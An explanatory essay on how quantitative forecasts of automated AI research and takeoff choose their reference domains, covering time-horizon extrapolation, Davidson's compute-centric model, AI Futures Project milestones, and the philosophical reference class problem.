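# How quantitative AI timeline and takeoff forecasts choose their reference domain

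## What a forecast of automated AI research takes from past experience

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already help the companies that build them do research, mainly by writing code. Forecasters try to estimate when these systems will be able to do the whole job, from choosing an experiment to interpreting its result, and how quickly AI will improve once they can. No research field has yet been fully automated, so forecasters have to base the pace on something else, such as the growth of the computing power that companies use for training, AI's progress in games, or the speed at which earlier technologies spread. A forecast's reference domain is the field, technology or measured trend whose observed pace the forecaster applies to the automation of AI research.

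### Level, rate and threshold

Most of these forecasts reduce to three numbers: where AI stands now on some measure, how fast that measure is rising, and the value at which research would count as automated. Suppose today's best system scores 10 on a test of research skill, the top score doubles every six months, and a company could hand its research over to AI at a score of 640. The score has to rise 64-fold, which is six doublings and takes three years. In general, the wait equals the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the threshold to the current level.

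Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the threshold, a threshold twice as high adds only one doubling, or six months. If the doubling time is nine months instead of six, the whole wait grows by half, from three years to four and a half. Growth may also be superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If each takes 10% less, the same six doublings need about 28 months instead of 36.

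Real thresholds are uncertain by far more than a factor of two. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, worked with the time horizon, the length of task, timed on skilled humans, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Their starting level was 15 minutes at 80% success, a figure that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured for one of Anthropic's models. For the rate they settled on a doubling every 4.5 months, a compromise between roughly 7 months over 2019–2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onward. On the threshold they disagreed: Lifland's central estimate was 10 years and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months. At a constant doubling time and 2,000 working hours to the year, Jurkovic's figure is about ten doublings away and Lifland's about sixteen, or 45 months against 73. (Their published dates came out sooner, largely because growth accelerates in many of their simulations.)

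Of the three numbers in that forecast, the level is a measurement, the rate is a measurement that also depends on a decision about which years to count, and the threshold is mostly judgement. Lifland's 80% range for the threshold ran from one month to 1,200 years. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview released in 2026, Lifland said that forecasters still lack a trend that most of them would extend in the same way, and don't agree on which point along it would amount to automated coding. Until they have both, Lifland thought, a forecast will depend heavily on the intuitions of whoever makes it.

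### Three ways of borrowing a pace

The most direct way to obtain a rate is to extrapolate a series already measured in AI development, such as training compute, the time horizon, or uplift (the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a stated kind of work). This assumes that the series will continue roughly as it has and that it tracks something research depends on. Either assumption can fail, but forecasters can keep testing the first against new data.

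No such series exists for some skills, including research taste, which is skill in choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Lifland told AXRP that there was hardly any public work on how quickly AI improves at it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a joint model of timelines and takeoff speeds by the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, therefore assumes that AI's research taste improves at a pace similar to its past progress on a variety of other measures. That pace is how fast AI moved through the human range, from ordinary practitioners to the best. The inference depends on research taste resembling the other skills in whatever governed their pace, which data about those skills cannot establish.

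When forecasters draw on past technologies, they usually do so to predict how quickly AI will be adopted. They look at diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and uses after its invention, and expect AI to face similar delays. They can therefore accept every claim about what AI will be able to do and still expect its effects to come slowly.

One forecast often mixes several sources. The AI Futures Model takes the date of automated coding from a measured series, the pace of research taste from other fields, and the rate at which new ideas become harder to find from AI's own record over roughly the past decade. Thresholds can come from yet another source. Several well-known models use the human brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI needs, then use trends in chips, spending and algorithms to estimate when it will arrive. It therefore makes more sense to ask where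 each number in a model comes from than to ask for the whole model's reference domain.

### Timelines and takeoff

A timeline forecast gives the date at which AI reaches a stated capability. A takeoff forecast gives the time AI needs to go from one high level of capability to a much higher one. Both use the same arithmetic. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) treats the length of takeoff as a distance divided by a speed. The distance, which he calls the effective FLOP gap, is how much effective training compute must grow. If the gap is four orders of magnitude and effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, takeoff lasts eight years. Davidson's full simulation lets AI speed up research along the way and varies the inputs, and its median is about three years.

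Different authors rarely measure takeoff from the same starting point. Davidson measured the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, measured from the automation of coding at one company to AI far better than the best human at every cognitive task, and their median estimate was about one year. Comparing that estimate with Davidson's three years reveals little about who expects faster progress, because the two intervals only partly overlap.

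Some models forecast timelines but not takeoff. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not separate research taste from software engineering, so its author interprets it only as a timelines model. Readers also cannot derive a takeoff forecast by subtracting one median date from another. Lifland told AXRP that his medians for automated coding and for AI better than top experts at virtually everything were three years apart, but his median for the interval between them was about 1.25 years. The two figures differ because both date distributions have long tails of late dates, and the medians of such distributions cannot simply be added or subtracted.

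### Compute, software and effective compute

Forecasters split AI progress into compute and software. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a system. Software is the algorithms, and in some accounts the data, that turn those operations into ability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. If a company triples its training compute in a year and doubles its software efficiency, its effective compute grows sixfold.

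Davidson divided the compute side further, into the money spent on the largest training run and the number of FLOP that a dollar buys. Because these two quantities and software efficiency multiply together, a forecaster can project the growth rate of each from its own history and add the rates. To forecast takeoff, Kokotajlo and Lifland held training compute fixed and looked only at software. They reasoned that a company can apply a better algorithm almost at once, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production.

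Some forecasts also plot trends against effective compute instead of calendar time. Lifland told AXRP that investment and hiring cannot keep growing at their recent rates into the 2030s, which would slow progress, and that automated research could speed it up. A trend plotted against calendar time hides both effects. Plotting it against effective compute shows how much ability has increased per unit of input, and the forecaster can then project the inputs separately.

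Effective compute has known faults as a measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, built its economic model *GATE* (2025) on it and conceded that it leaves out the availability and quality of data, reduces all algorithmic progress to one dimension, and misses improvements that help more at some scales of training than at others. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project was calling the idea that a single training-compute number determines capability "increasingly fraught", and its website had switched to showing a composite of benchmark scores by default.

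### The milestones

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Jurkovic published forecasts of when AI would reach the level of a superhuman coder (SC), which can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. The definition requires that the company could use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks on average 30 times as fast as the best engineer. An SC need not be good at deciding which experiments to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that it would speed up coding about a hundredfold but research as a whole only about fivefold, because experiments would still take time and people would still have to choose and interpret them.

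In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved to a weaker milestone, the Automated Coder (AC), which drops the thirtyfold requirements. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines AC as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland's median was 2030 for SC in April 2025 and 2032 for AC at the end of that year. Because AC is the easier target, his forecast for a given level of capability had become later by more than those two years.

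The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) adds research taste to coding. The 2025 definition again required 30 times the speed and 30 times the numbers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) loosens this to the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The milestones in rising order of difficulty are AC, SC and SAR, although Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first SC would already be a SAR or very close to one.

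### Capability and economic effect

All of these milestones describe what AI can do, which is different from what it will change in the economy. By Davidson's definition, AI can "readily" perform a task if using it would be profitable and an organisation could make the necessary adjustments within a year, whether or not any organisation does so. In a companion essay, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), Davidson expected about three years between AI being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks and being able to do all of them, but about ten years between its actual use in 20% of economic tasks and its use in more than 95%. Davidson expected use to follow ability closely inside AI research, because regulation is less of an obstacle there and the companies have strong reasons to deploy their own systems. If that is right, the slow spread of earlier technologies through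 the economy is weaker evidence about the automation of AI research than about growth or jobs.

The forecasts fall into three families. Compute-based models project growth in effective compute up to an estimated requirement. Davidson built one to estimate how long AI would take to go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to automating all of them, and Epoch AI built *GATE* to estimate how such automation would affect output and investment. Coding-milestone forecasts extrapolate a measure of AI's coding ability to estimate when AI companies will be able to automate their own research. Skeptical economic models use the share of tasks that AI can profitably take over and the slow adoption of past technologies to estimate how much AI will add to productivity or output over a given period. *GATE* also forecasts economic effects, but it is not a skeptical model.

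### How one group of forecasters explained its choice

Forecasters seldom describe the alternatives to their own reference domain. The AI Futures Project did in December 2025, when it compared five ways of forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can.

The group gave little weight to deferring to experts. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation. Prediction markets pointed to 2030, and the most optimistic AI companies predicted 2027 or 2028. The group concluded that there was no consensus to defer to and that most experts had not thought hard about the question. It considered informed intuition indispensable but hard to aggregate, and its best guess was that extrapolating trends has the better record.

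The group next considered revenue, which can be projected from its current level and growth rate to a threshold. The leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that pace it would reach $100 trillion, about the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gave this projection some weight, but noted that every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually levelled off and that nobody knows what revenue would correspond to AGI.

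The fourth method estimates the compute that AGI requires from the human brain. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg pioneered it, Ajeya Cotra refined it in 2020 with a median forecast of 2050, and both Davidson's model and *GATE* use it. The AI Futures Project credited the approach with a "surprisingly good track record", meaning good compared with what the forecasters' contemporaries would probably have said. That assessment is generous, because Moravec's first date, 2010, passed without AGI, and the dates that Kurzweil and Legg gave, in the late 2020s, had not yet arrived.

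The group itself chose to extend a benchmark trend, METR's time horizon, and to use it to set the effective compute that automated coding would require. It argued that measured performance on coding tasks is now better evidence of that requirement than an analogy with the brain, and that this benchmark seemed the best suited to extrapolation toward very capable systems. The group granted that benchmark trends sometimes break and that benchmarks are only a proxy for real work. It also suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Its simulations nevertheless run into the 2050s and beyond, decades further than that rule supports for a trend that starts in 2019.

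The best available series may still not be good enough, and the forecasters knew this. Kokotajlo wrote that he was "quite nervous" about relying so heavily on the time horizon, and that a trend in coding uplift would be much better if the data existed. He defended the model by saying that "there isn't any single other method I trust more".

The data on uplift, mostly surveys of AI companies' staff, improved during 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave uplift the most weight and listed two weaknesses of the time horizon: nobody knows what value corresponds to AC, and people disagree sharply about how superexponential the trend should be. In November, Lifland and colleagues compared five simple models, whose inputs included research taste, reported speed-ups and Anthropic's own figures for automated tasks. None extrapolated the time horizon.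 All the authors now expected SAR in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

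## The problem of choosing a reference class

The AI Futures Project had reasons for giving less weight to the time horizon and more to uplift, but no general rule required the change. Philosophers have been looking for such a rule since the nineteenth century, though they started from the simpler question of which past cases should determine the probability of a new one.

### One case, many classes

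A reference class is a set of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses to estimate the outcome of a new case. Suppose a 70-year-old marathon runner wants to know their chance of living to 85. According to an insurer's figures, 60% of 70-year-olds live another fifteen years, and so do 95% of marathon runners. Both figures can be accurate. The runner belongs to both groups, neither group contains the other, and the insurer has too few records of 70-year-old marathon runners to calculate a figure for them.

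The difficulty of choosing a reference class is a general one, known as the reference class problem. A case belongs to many classes, the outcome's frequency differs between them, and the data alone do not determine which frequency to assign to the case.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that a probability is a frequency in a long series of cases, so he could not avoid the problem of choosing a reference class. He advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works when one class lies inside another, as 70-year-old women lie inside 70-year-olds, but it doesn't settle the runner's case, where neither class contains the other. A forecaster who keeps narrowing the class also eventually runs out of data, because a detailed enough description of any case fits only that case.

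*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the problem also affects rivals of the frequency view, though many philosophers have treated it as an objection to the frequency view alone. The classical view counts equally possible cases, so the probability depends on which cases one treats as equally possible. The logical view measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, and the result varies with the evidence and the language used to state it. The propensity view defines a probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, and people can describe the same set-up in more or less detail.

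On the remaining view, subjectivism, a probability is a person's degree of belief. A subjectivist who asks only that beliefs be consistent with one another avoids the problem, but must then accept almost any number, and it is hard to see why anyone should act on such a number. A subjectivist who also wants beliefs to match observed frequencies has to say which frequencies. Hájek therefore claims that every account of probability informative enough to guide action faces the problem. He proposes treating all probabilities as conditional, so that the runner's chance given age and the runner's chance given marathon running are two different quantities that don't contradict each other. He concedes that this doesn't tell the runner which one to plan around.

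### The outside view, and why it works for roads

Psychologists came to the same choice by studying errors in prediction. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, distinguished information about the case itself from information about how similar cases had turned out, and argued that people neglect the latter. For example, a building is finished on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or unusual weather. Each of these is unlikely, but the chance of at least one is substantial. Someone who asks how long similar buildings usually take accounts for these delays without having to list them. Forecasters now call this the outside view, and reasoning from the details of the case the inside view.

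Kahneman and Tversky wanted experts to combine what they knew about a case with the average for its class. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when the average for its category is 4,000. If the publisher could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, a rough index of accuracy is 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. The corrected estimate is then the category average plus 0.6 of the 8,000-copy gap, or 8,800 copies. With an index of 0.1, it would be 4,800, close to the category average. The choice of class therefore matters most when forecasters have the least insight into the case.

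*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells the best-known illustration, which comes from Kahneman's own work on a school curriculum in Israel. The team members' estimates of how long they would need ranged from 18 to 30 months. One of them, an expert on curricula, then tried to recall comparable teams. About 40% of those teams had given up and the rest had taken at least seven years, while Kahneman's team went on to take eight.

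Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure with three steps. The forecaster identifies a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison, then works out the distribution of outcomes in that class and places the new project in it. For British roads, Flyvbjerg used 172 finished projects. Planners who accepted a 50% risk of overspending had to add 15% to their budget, and those who accepted only a 20% risk had to add 32%. For rail, the additions were 40% and 57%. The promoter of a planned Edinburgh tram line with a base cost of £255 million had asked for about £320 million. Consultants applied the rail figures and found that the budget would have to be £400 million to have an 80% chance of being enough.

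This worked because the projects were numerous and finished, and one measure, the percentage by which cost exceeded budget, applied to all of them. Statistical tests also indicated that projects within a category carried similar risks. It helped, too, that the errors had common causes in planners' optimism and their incentive to understate costs. Someone still had to draw the boundaries between categories. Flyvbjerg's scheme counts a guided bus as a road project but a guided bus on tracks as a rail project. On a £255 million budget, that distinction would move the 80% figure from about £337 million to £400 million, a difference planners can tolerate.

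Flyvbjerg and his co-authors wrote in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) that finding the right class "involves both art and science". They accepted that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all historical precedent. Flyvbjerg had also warned that the choice gets harder for unfamiliar technologies. Kahneman and Tversky called some forecasts "essentially unique", meaning that hardly any relevant distribution exists, and one of their examples was the date by which someone would find an effective cure for leukemia. Forecasting when AI research will be automated looks much more like forecasting the date of that cure than like forecasting the cost of a road.

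### Reference class tennis

The most influential dispute over reference classes for AI began in 2008 between Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. Hanson's reference class was the great accelerations of the world economy. His *IEEE Spectrum* article, *Economics of the Singularity*, estimated that output doubled about every 900 years for most of the past seven millennia and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution, roughly 60 times faster. The earlier move to farming had raised the growth rate about 250 times, according to the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, which summarizes Hanson's work and adds that the industrial economy has now lasted for about as many doublings as the farming economy did. With another jump in the same range, output would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson also inferred from these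 cases that the gains would spread fairly widely, so one small project would not take over the world.

Yudkowsky drew on the evolution of human intelligence. The human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet only humans have science and industry. If fairly modest changes to a mind can matter so much, an AI that improves its own design might pull ahead very quickly. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this at length in blog posts that they later published as a book, but they did not reach agreement.

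In *The Weak Inside View* (2008), Yudkowsky objected to extending a trend past a change in whatever had been producing it. He saw this objection as more than a proposal for a better reference class. His example was Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. Human engineers had produced that trend, so it could not be used to predict how fast chips would improve once minds running a million times faster were designing them. He expected progress to speed up but declined to say by how much, because he thought reasoning about causes supported only loose, qualitative conclusions in such a case.

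A commenter reasonably replied that computers had been helping to design chips for decades, and that each generation had needed more of that help just to keep the doubling time constant. On this view, the trend already included a large increase in machine intelligence, which rising difficulty had offset. Yudkowsky answered that he did not know how to take the disagreement further. The dispute continues in a different form among forecasters who estimate how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

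This kind of stalemate, in which each side names a different class and neither can show that its own is the right one, has been called "reference class tennis" since at least 2009. In *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, taw (2009) pointed out that climate scientists belong both to mainstream science, which is usually right, and to highly politicised science, which taw thought was often wrong. Yudkowsky commented that a remarkable number of disputes ended in "a game of reference class tennis". According to taw, people avoid the problem only if they agree on the classes in advance, as planners can for public works.

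Yudkowsky generalized this complaint in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), objecting that people who take the outside view each pick their own reference class and so reach conflicting answers. He also thought the answers were too precise, because in his view nobody knew enough to say that the next mode of growth would have a doubling time of between a month and a year. *Model Combination and Adjustment* (Muehlhauser 2013) quotes both complaints, along with Hanson's response that he had never claimed that one analogy was true and the rest false. Hanson preferred categories that a substantial intellectual community had already found useful on related problems.

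Kokotajlo (2021), who later led the AI Futures Project, thought the term "outside view" had become part of the problem. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, he reports hearing people use it for reference class forecasting, but also for extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, adjusting for a suspected bias, and distrusting whatever sounds like science fiction. Ajeya Cotra's compute-based model appears on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and worried that people were giving the other methods credit that reference class forecasting had earned. He also distinguished a reference class from an analogy, which has fewer cases and looser similarities.

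One reviewer of Kokotajlo's essay objected that people misuse plenty of good concepts. Another commenter liked the essay but saw a useful difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Both seem right, but neither refutes Kokotajlo's main point. By his definitions, most forecasts of automated AI research are trend extrapolations or analogies. Hanson's forecast is closer to an analogy because it drew on two jumps in growth, compared with Flyvbjerg's 172 roads. The AI Futures Project's assumption that research taste will improve about as fast as other skills did is also closer to an analogy. Evidence that the outside view beats planners' intuitions about construction costs is little help in judging whether such methods are accurate.

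### The skeptic's argument

A skeptic can turn the history of these disputes into an argument against using reference classes here at all:

1. The automation of AI research has no precedent.
2. Several reference classes fit it.
3. Those classes give widely different answers.
4. No neutral rule selects one of them.

It would follow that a forecast resting on a reference class reflects the forecaster's choice more than it reflects the evidence.

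Automating a whole research field has no precedent, but neither does any particular bridge, if it is described fully. The lack of precedent matters only if the new features affect the quantity being forecast. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that changing the quantity can help, since development projects in different technologies are much easier to compare by percentage of overspending than by cost. Similarly, forecasters have no earlier automations of AI research to compare, but they can check how far the many earlier forecasts of AI milestones missed. Parts of the event also have a record, since AI already writes much of the code. The lack of precedent matters more in takeoff forecasts than in timeline forecasts. Until AI can run research alone, people still set much of its pace, as they did while the trends were forming. A takeoff forecast has to cover the period when they no longer do.

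Several classes fit. Besides growth modes and human evolution, forecasters have cited AI's progress in games and driving, the spread of electricity, and the recent record of AI itself. But many of these are evidence about different questions. The spread of electricity is evidence about how fast firms adopt a technology, and has little bearing on when the technology will be good enough to adopt. Other classes fit only by description. A commenter on taw's post gave the example of meeting a bear, which is both a land mammal, like many harmless animals, and a predator, like many dangerous ones. People immediately class the bear with the predators because they know what makes predators dangerous and know that bears have it. Knowing the causes can shorten the list of candidate classes, but it usually won't leave just one.

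It is plausible, as skeptics claim, that different reference classes give widely different dates, but a list of published dates exaggerates the support for this. The revenue trend that the AI Futures Project examined in 2025 pointed to the end of 2031, while Cotra's 2020 brain-based estimate had a median of 2050. Part of this gap of nearly two decades comes from the five years between the two estimates, and part comes from their different thresholds. A fair test would compare forecasts made at the same time, for the same milestone, that differ only in their reference class.

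The claim that no neutral rule selects a class is the hardest to answer, and Hájek's argument suggests that no theory of probability will supply such a rule. But a forecaster can have good reasons to reject some classes without a rule that selects one. Skeptics face the same problem. Someone who says that research will stay in human hands for decades because big technological changes usually take decades has also chosen a class, as has someone who says that predictions of upheaval usually fail. If the argument is sound, it counts against confident late dates as much as confident early ones. The reasonable response would be a wide range of dates, but the four premises don't determine where to centre that range.

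### Combining several classes

The most common recommendation is to use more than one class. Muehlhauser proposed weighting several classes by relevance, combining the results, and then adjusting for anything important they leave out. He pointed out that the most accurate political forecasters in Philip Tetlock's research tended to draw on many perspectives. He also suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that forecasters choose the class.

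A forecaster who combines several reference classes must still choose how much weight to give each one. Suppose a forecaster uses three classes to estimate how many years it will take until AI can run AI research by itself: trends in AI's own capabilities, other skills that AI has mastered, and older technologies. The trends will probably continue and give an early date, but they might stall, and then the wait would be long. The probabilities in this example are invented and spread evenly within each period.

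| Reference class | Under 5 years | 5–20 years | 20–40 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own trends | 80% | 5% | 15% | 3 years |
| Other skills AI has mastered | 60% | 5% | 35% | 4 years |
| Older technologies | 0% | 5% | 95% | 29 years |
| All three, equally weighted | 46.7% | 5% | 48.3% | 15 years |

The combined forecast gives a 46.7% probability to the first five years, so it needs another 3.3 points to reach the median. That is two-thirds of the 5% assigned to the period from 5 to 20 years, which puts the median ten years into that period, at 15 years. None of the three classes has a median near that, and each gives the whole period a probability of only 5%. A reader who saw only the combined median would plan for a period in which the event is unlikely under all three classes.

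The median is also unstable. If the weight on older technologies falls to 20%, with the rest split equally, the median drops to about four and a half years. If the weight rises to 40%, the median is 21 years. Someone might also argue that the first two classes should count as one because both draw on the recent history of AI. Giving the combined class and older technologies half the weight each moves the median to 23 years, even though there is no new evidence about AI. Reporting the two clusters of dates, and what would decide between them, would be more informative than reporting the median.

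A more technical version of the remedy has the same limits. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay described tests by Monteith and colleagues of two ways to combine statistical models. Ordinary Bayesian averaging assumes that exactly one of the models is correct, and it shifts almost all the weight to one of them as data accumulate. Monteith and colleagues got better predictions by using data to choose among mixtures of models. But this requires cases with known outcomes, and a forecaster of automated research has none.

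It is also unclear how large the final adjustment should be. In Muehlhauser's illustration, a diner picks a restaurant using reviews and friends' opinions, then eats a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. The diner should obviously ignore the reviews for that hour, because the fruit's effect is strong and well measured. In AI forecasting, people often propose adjusting for AI speeding up its own development, but they disagree about the size of that effect as much as they disagree about which reference class to use.

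### Choosing by cause, by record or by fit

Other remedies try to rank the classes before combining them. Muehlhauser's criterion was that an outside view works best when the cases in the class have a causal structure similar to the new case's. This explains why the record of other roads is a good guide to a new road, and it gives a reason to forecast automated coding from AI's progress at programming rather than from, say, the growth of railways.

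To apply the criterion, though, a forecaster needs to know what governs the pace of what they are forecasting, and people turn to reference classes largely because they don't know that. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about the classes because they disagreed about the causes. Special pleading is also a danger. A LessWrong comment, *Meta question here*, suggests that reference classes work because a simple boundary stops forecasters from fooling themselves. Its example is cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival. Grouped with other promises of very long life, such as alchemists' elixirs, cryonics looks hopeless. Its advocates would rather group it with medical procedures that have a scientific theory behind them. Each extra condition on the class may be justified, but it also gives the forecaster another chance to reach the answer they wanted.

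The speed of computer chips is a useful test of the value of causal knowledge, which in this case helped the industry see where a trend might break but not whether it would. In 2008 Yudkowsky could not think of a historical case in which extrapolating a trend and understanding its causes led to different predictions. Muehlhauser offered the speed of single processors, which rose for decades and then stalled in 2004 because engineers could not control power use and heat. Critics in the comments suspected hindsight, so a researcher checked the semiconductor industry's own forecasts. The reports had identified the physical obstacles well in advance and had placed a possible wall between 2003 and 2005, which was about right. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that the wall would stop progress, and the speeds projected in the reports from 2001 to 2005, which the reports called targets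 rather than predictions, were far too high.

Hanson wanted people to choose concepts with a good record. Because new concepts are easy to invent, he wanted them tested on nearby questions, where evidence is plentiful, before being applied to distant ones. This favors classes that have worked before and makes it harder to invent one to suit a particular forecast. However, a record covers only the conditions under which it was compiled. The trend in processor speed had an excellent record in 2003, shortly before it slowed. Forecasters also still have to decide which questions count as nearby, which is another choice of reference class.

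The last remedy is to choose the class statistically. A forecaster treats each class as a model, tests how well it predicts cases not used to build it, penalises needless complexity and keeps the best performer. A commenter replying to taw proposed something similar for scientific controversies, which was to collect many past disputes, record their features and who turned out to be right, and see which rules of thumb the data support. An insurer can also use this method, because when two models disagree about thousands of customers, it will soon have thousands of outcomes to test them against.

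Forecasters have too few outcomes to test which reference class predicts best. Automated AI research will supply only one, after the forecast has stopped being useful, and the earlier jumps in economic growth add only two more. Forecasters can get more data by checking how well the earlier points in each series predict the next few, but short-run success may not separate models that disagree in the long run. For example, steady growth with a doubling every six months looks much like superexponential growth that starts at the same pace but takes 10% less time for each successive doubling. After two doublings, the superexponential series is ahead by less than three weeks, which measurement noise could easily hide. After six, it is ahead by about eight months.

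## Forecasts based on training compute

The oldest quantitative forecasts of human-level AI base their threshold on the human brain, because it is the only system known to do everything people can do. They use the growth of computing power to estimate when AI will reach that threshold. Forecasters have revised their estimates of both the threshold and the growth rate many times since the 1980s, but Davidson's model and Epoch AI's *GATE* still start from these two quantities.

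### From matching the brain to training one

The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, estimated how many operations a brain performs per second and projected when computers would match it. Moravec's first date, 2010, was for supercomputers. He expected personal computers to reach that speed by 2030, according to the AI Futures Project, and in 1999 he moved his date to 2040. Kurzweil and Legg have kept to the late 2020s for more than twenty years.

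By 2023, computers had reached the brain's estimated speed, but nobody had trained an AI that used that speed as well as the brain does. A 2020 investigation for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the early work on AI forecasting, concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain does. In his full *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Davidson calculated that anyone could rent that much computing power for about $10 an hour.

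In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation, therefore estimated how much compute the training would take. Her report, which forecasters call Bio Anchors, combined six estimates. One is the computation a human brain performs in 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the largest training run of 2022. Another is the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The other four are estimates of what a neural network would need, based on the size of the brain or the genome and on how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network improves it.

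*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that the combined distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and that Cotra spent most of her time on it and relatively little on how fast hardware and algorithms would improve and spending would grow. The distribution's median was about 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole comparison, in a dispute that Scott Alexander discussed in *Biological Anchors* (2022). He argued that a machine need not use computation in anything like the way a brain does, so the brain's consumption is little evidence of the machine's. The brain shows that some finite amount of computation is enough for general intelligence, but a different design could need a different amount, and a range of 20 orders of magnitude suggests that the brain cannot settle how much.

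### How Davidson's model works

In Cotra's forecast, hardware and algorithms improve at steady rates until somebody can afford a large enough training run. Davidson kept her threshold for the size of that run but made the rates depend on how much people invest and how much of the research AI can do.

Davidson's threshold for AGI is 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, ten times Cotra's median, because his endpoint is harder to reach. Cotra was forecasting AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution, whereas Davidson's AGI can readily perform every cognitive task. With an effective FLOP gap of 10,000, AI that can perform 20% of tasks requires 10³² FLOP.

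The model interpolates the compute needed for other shares of tasks, as Davidson's companion essay *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* explains. With his preferred settings, AI can do half of all tasks at about 5 × 10³³ FLOP and a tenth at about 10³¹. The model calculates these values from the threshold and the gap, not from evidence about which tasks AI will learn first.

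The simulation then moves forward in small steps, each time calculating the effective compute of the largest training run and, from that, the share of tasks that AI can now do. AI takes over those tasks, people move to the remaining ones, and hardware research, software research and the whole economy speed up. This raises effective compute in the next step. Once AI can do 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" and spending climbs faster. To guess how much faster, Davidson looked at the semiconductor industry, wartime munitions production, and American defence and space research after the Second World War.

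The speed-up depends on the share of research tasks that AI has automated, *x*. If AI only matches what people used to produce on those tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and total output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *x*). If AI does far more on its tasks than people did, the factor can reach 1/(1 − *x*)³, given Davidson's guess about how much the unautomated tasks limit total output. Automating half the tasks thus multiplies research output by between two and eight. Physical equipment and the compute available for experiments impose further limits. A separate input, the returns to research, determines how much algorithms improve for each increase in research effort. Davidson fitted it to past software progress.

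### The evidence for a 10,000-fold gap

Davidson considered the gap second only to the training requirement among inputs that are both very important and very uncertain. His full report lists eight kinds of evidence and gives each a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | Domain | Gap, in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirement | Mainly the human brain, through Cotra's estimate | At most 12 | 5 |
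| Limits of AI in 2022 | AI's abilities and revenue | At most about 9 | 3 |
| Horizon length | Theory of AI training | More than 5 | 2 |
| Differences between domains | Language benchmarks, game-playing AI | More than 3, best guess 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Improvement within one domain | GPT language models, Go | More than 4, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Animal brain size | Chimpanzees, rats and humans | Best guess 3, possibly 1 | 2 |
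| Human brain size | Brain volume and IQ | Best guess 2–3, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | Organisation of work | Smaller, no figure | 4 |

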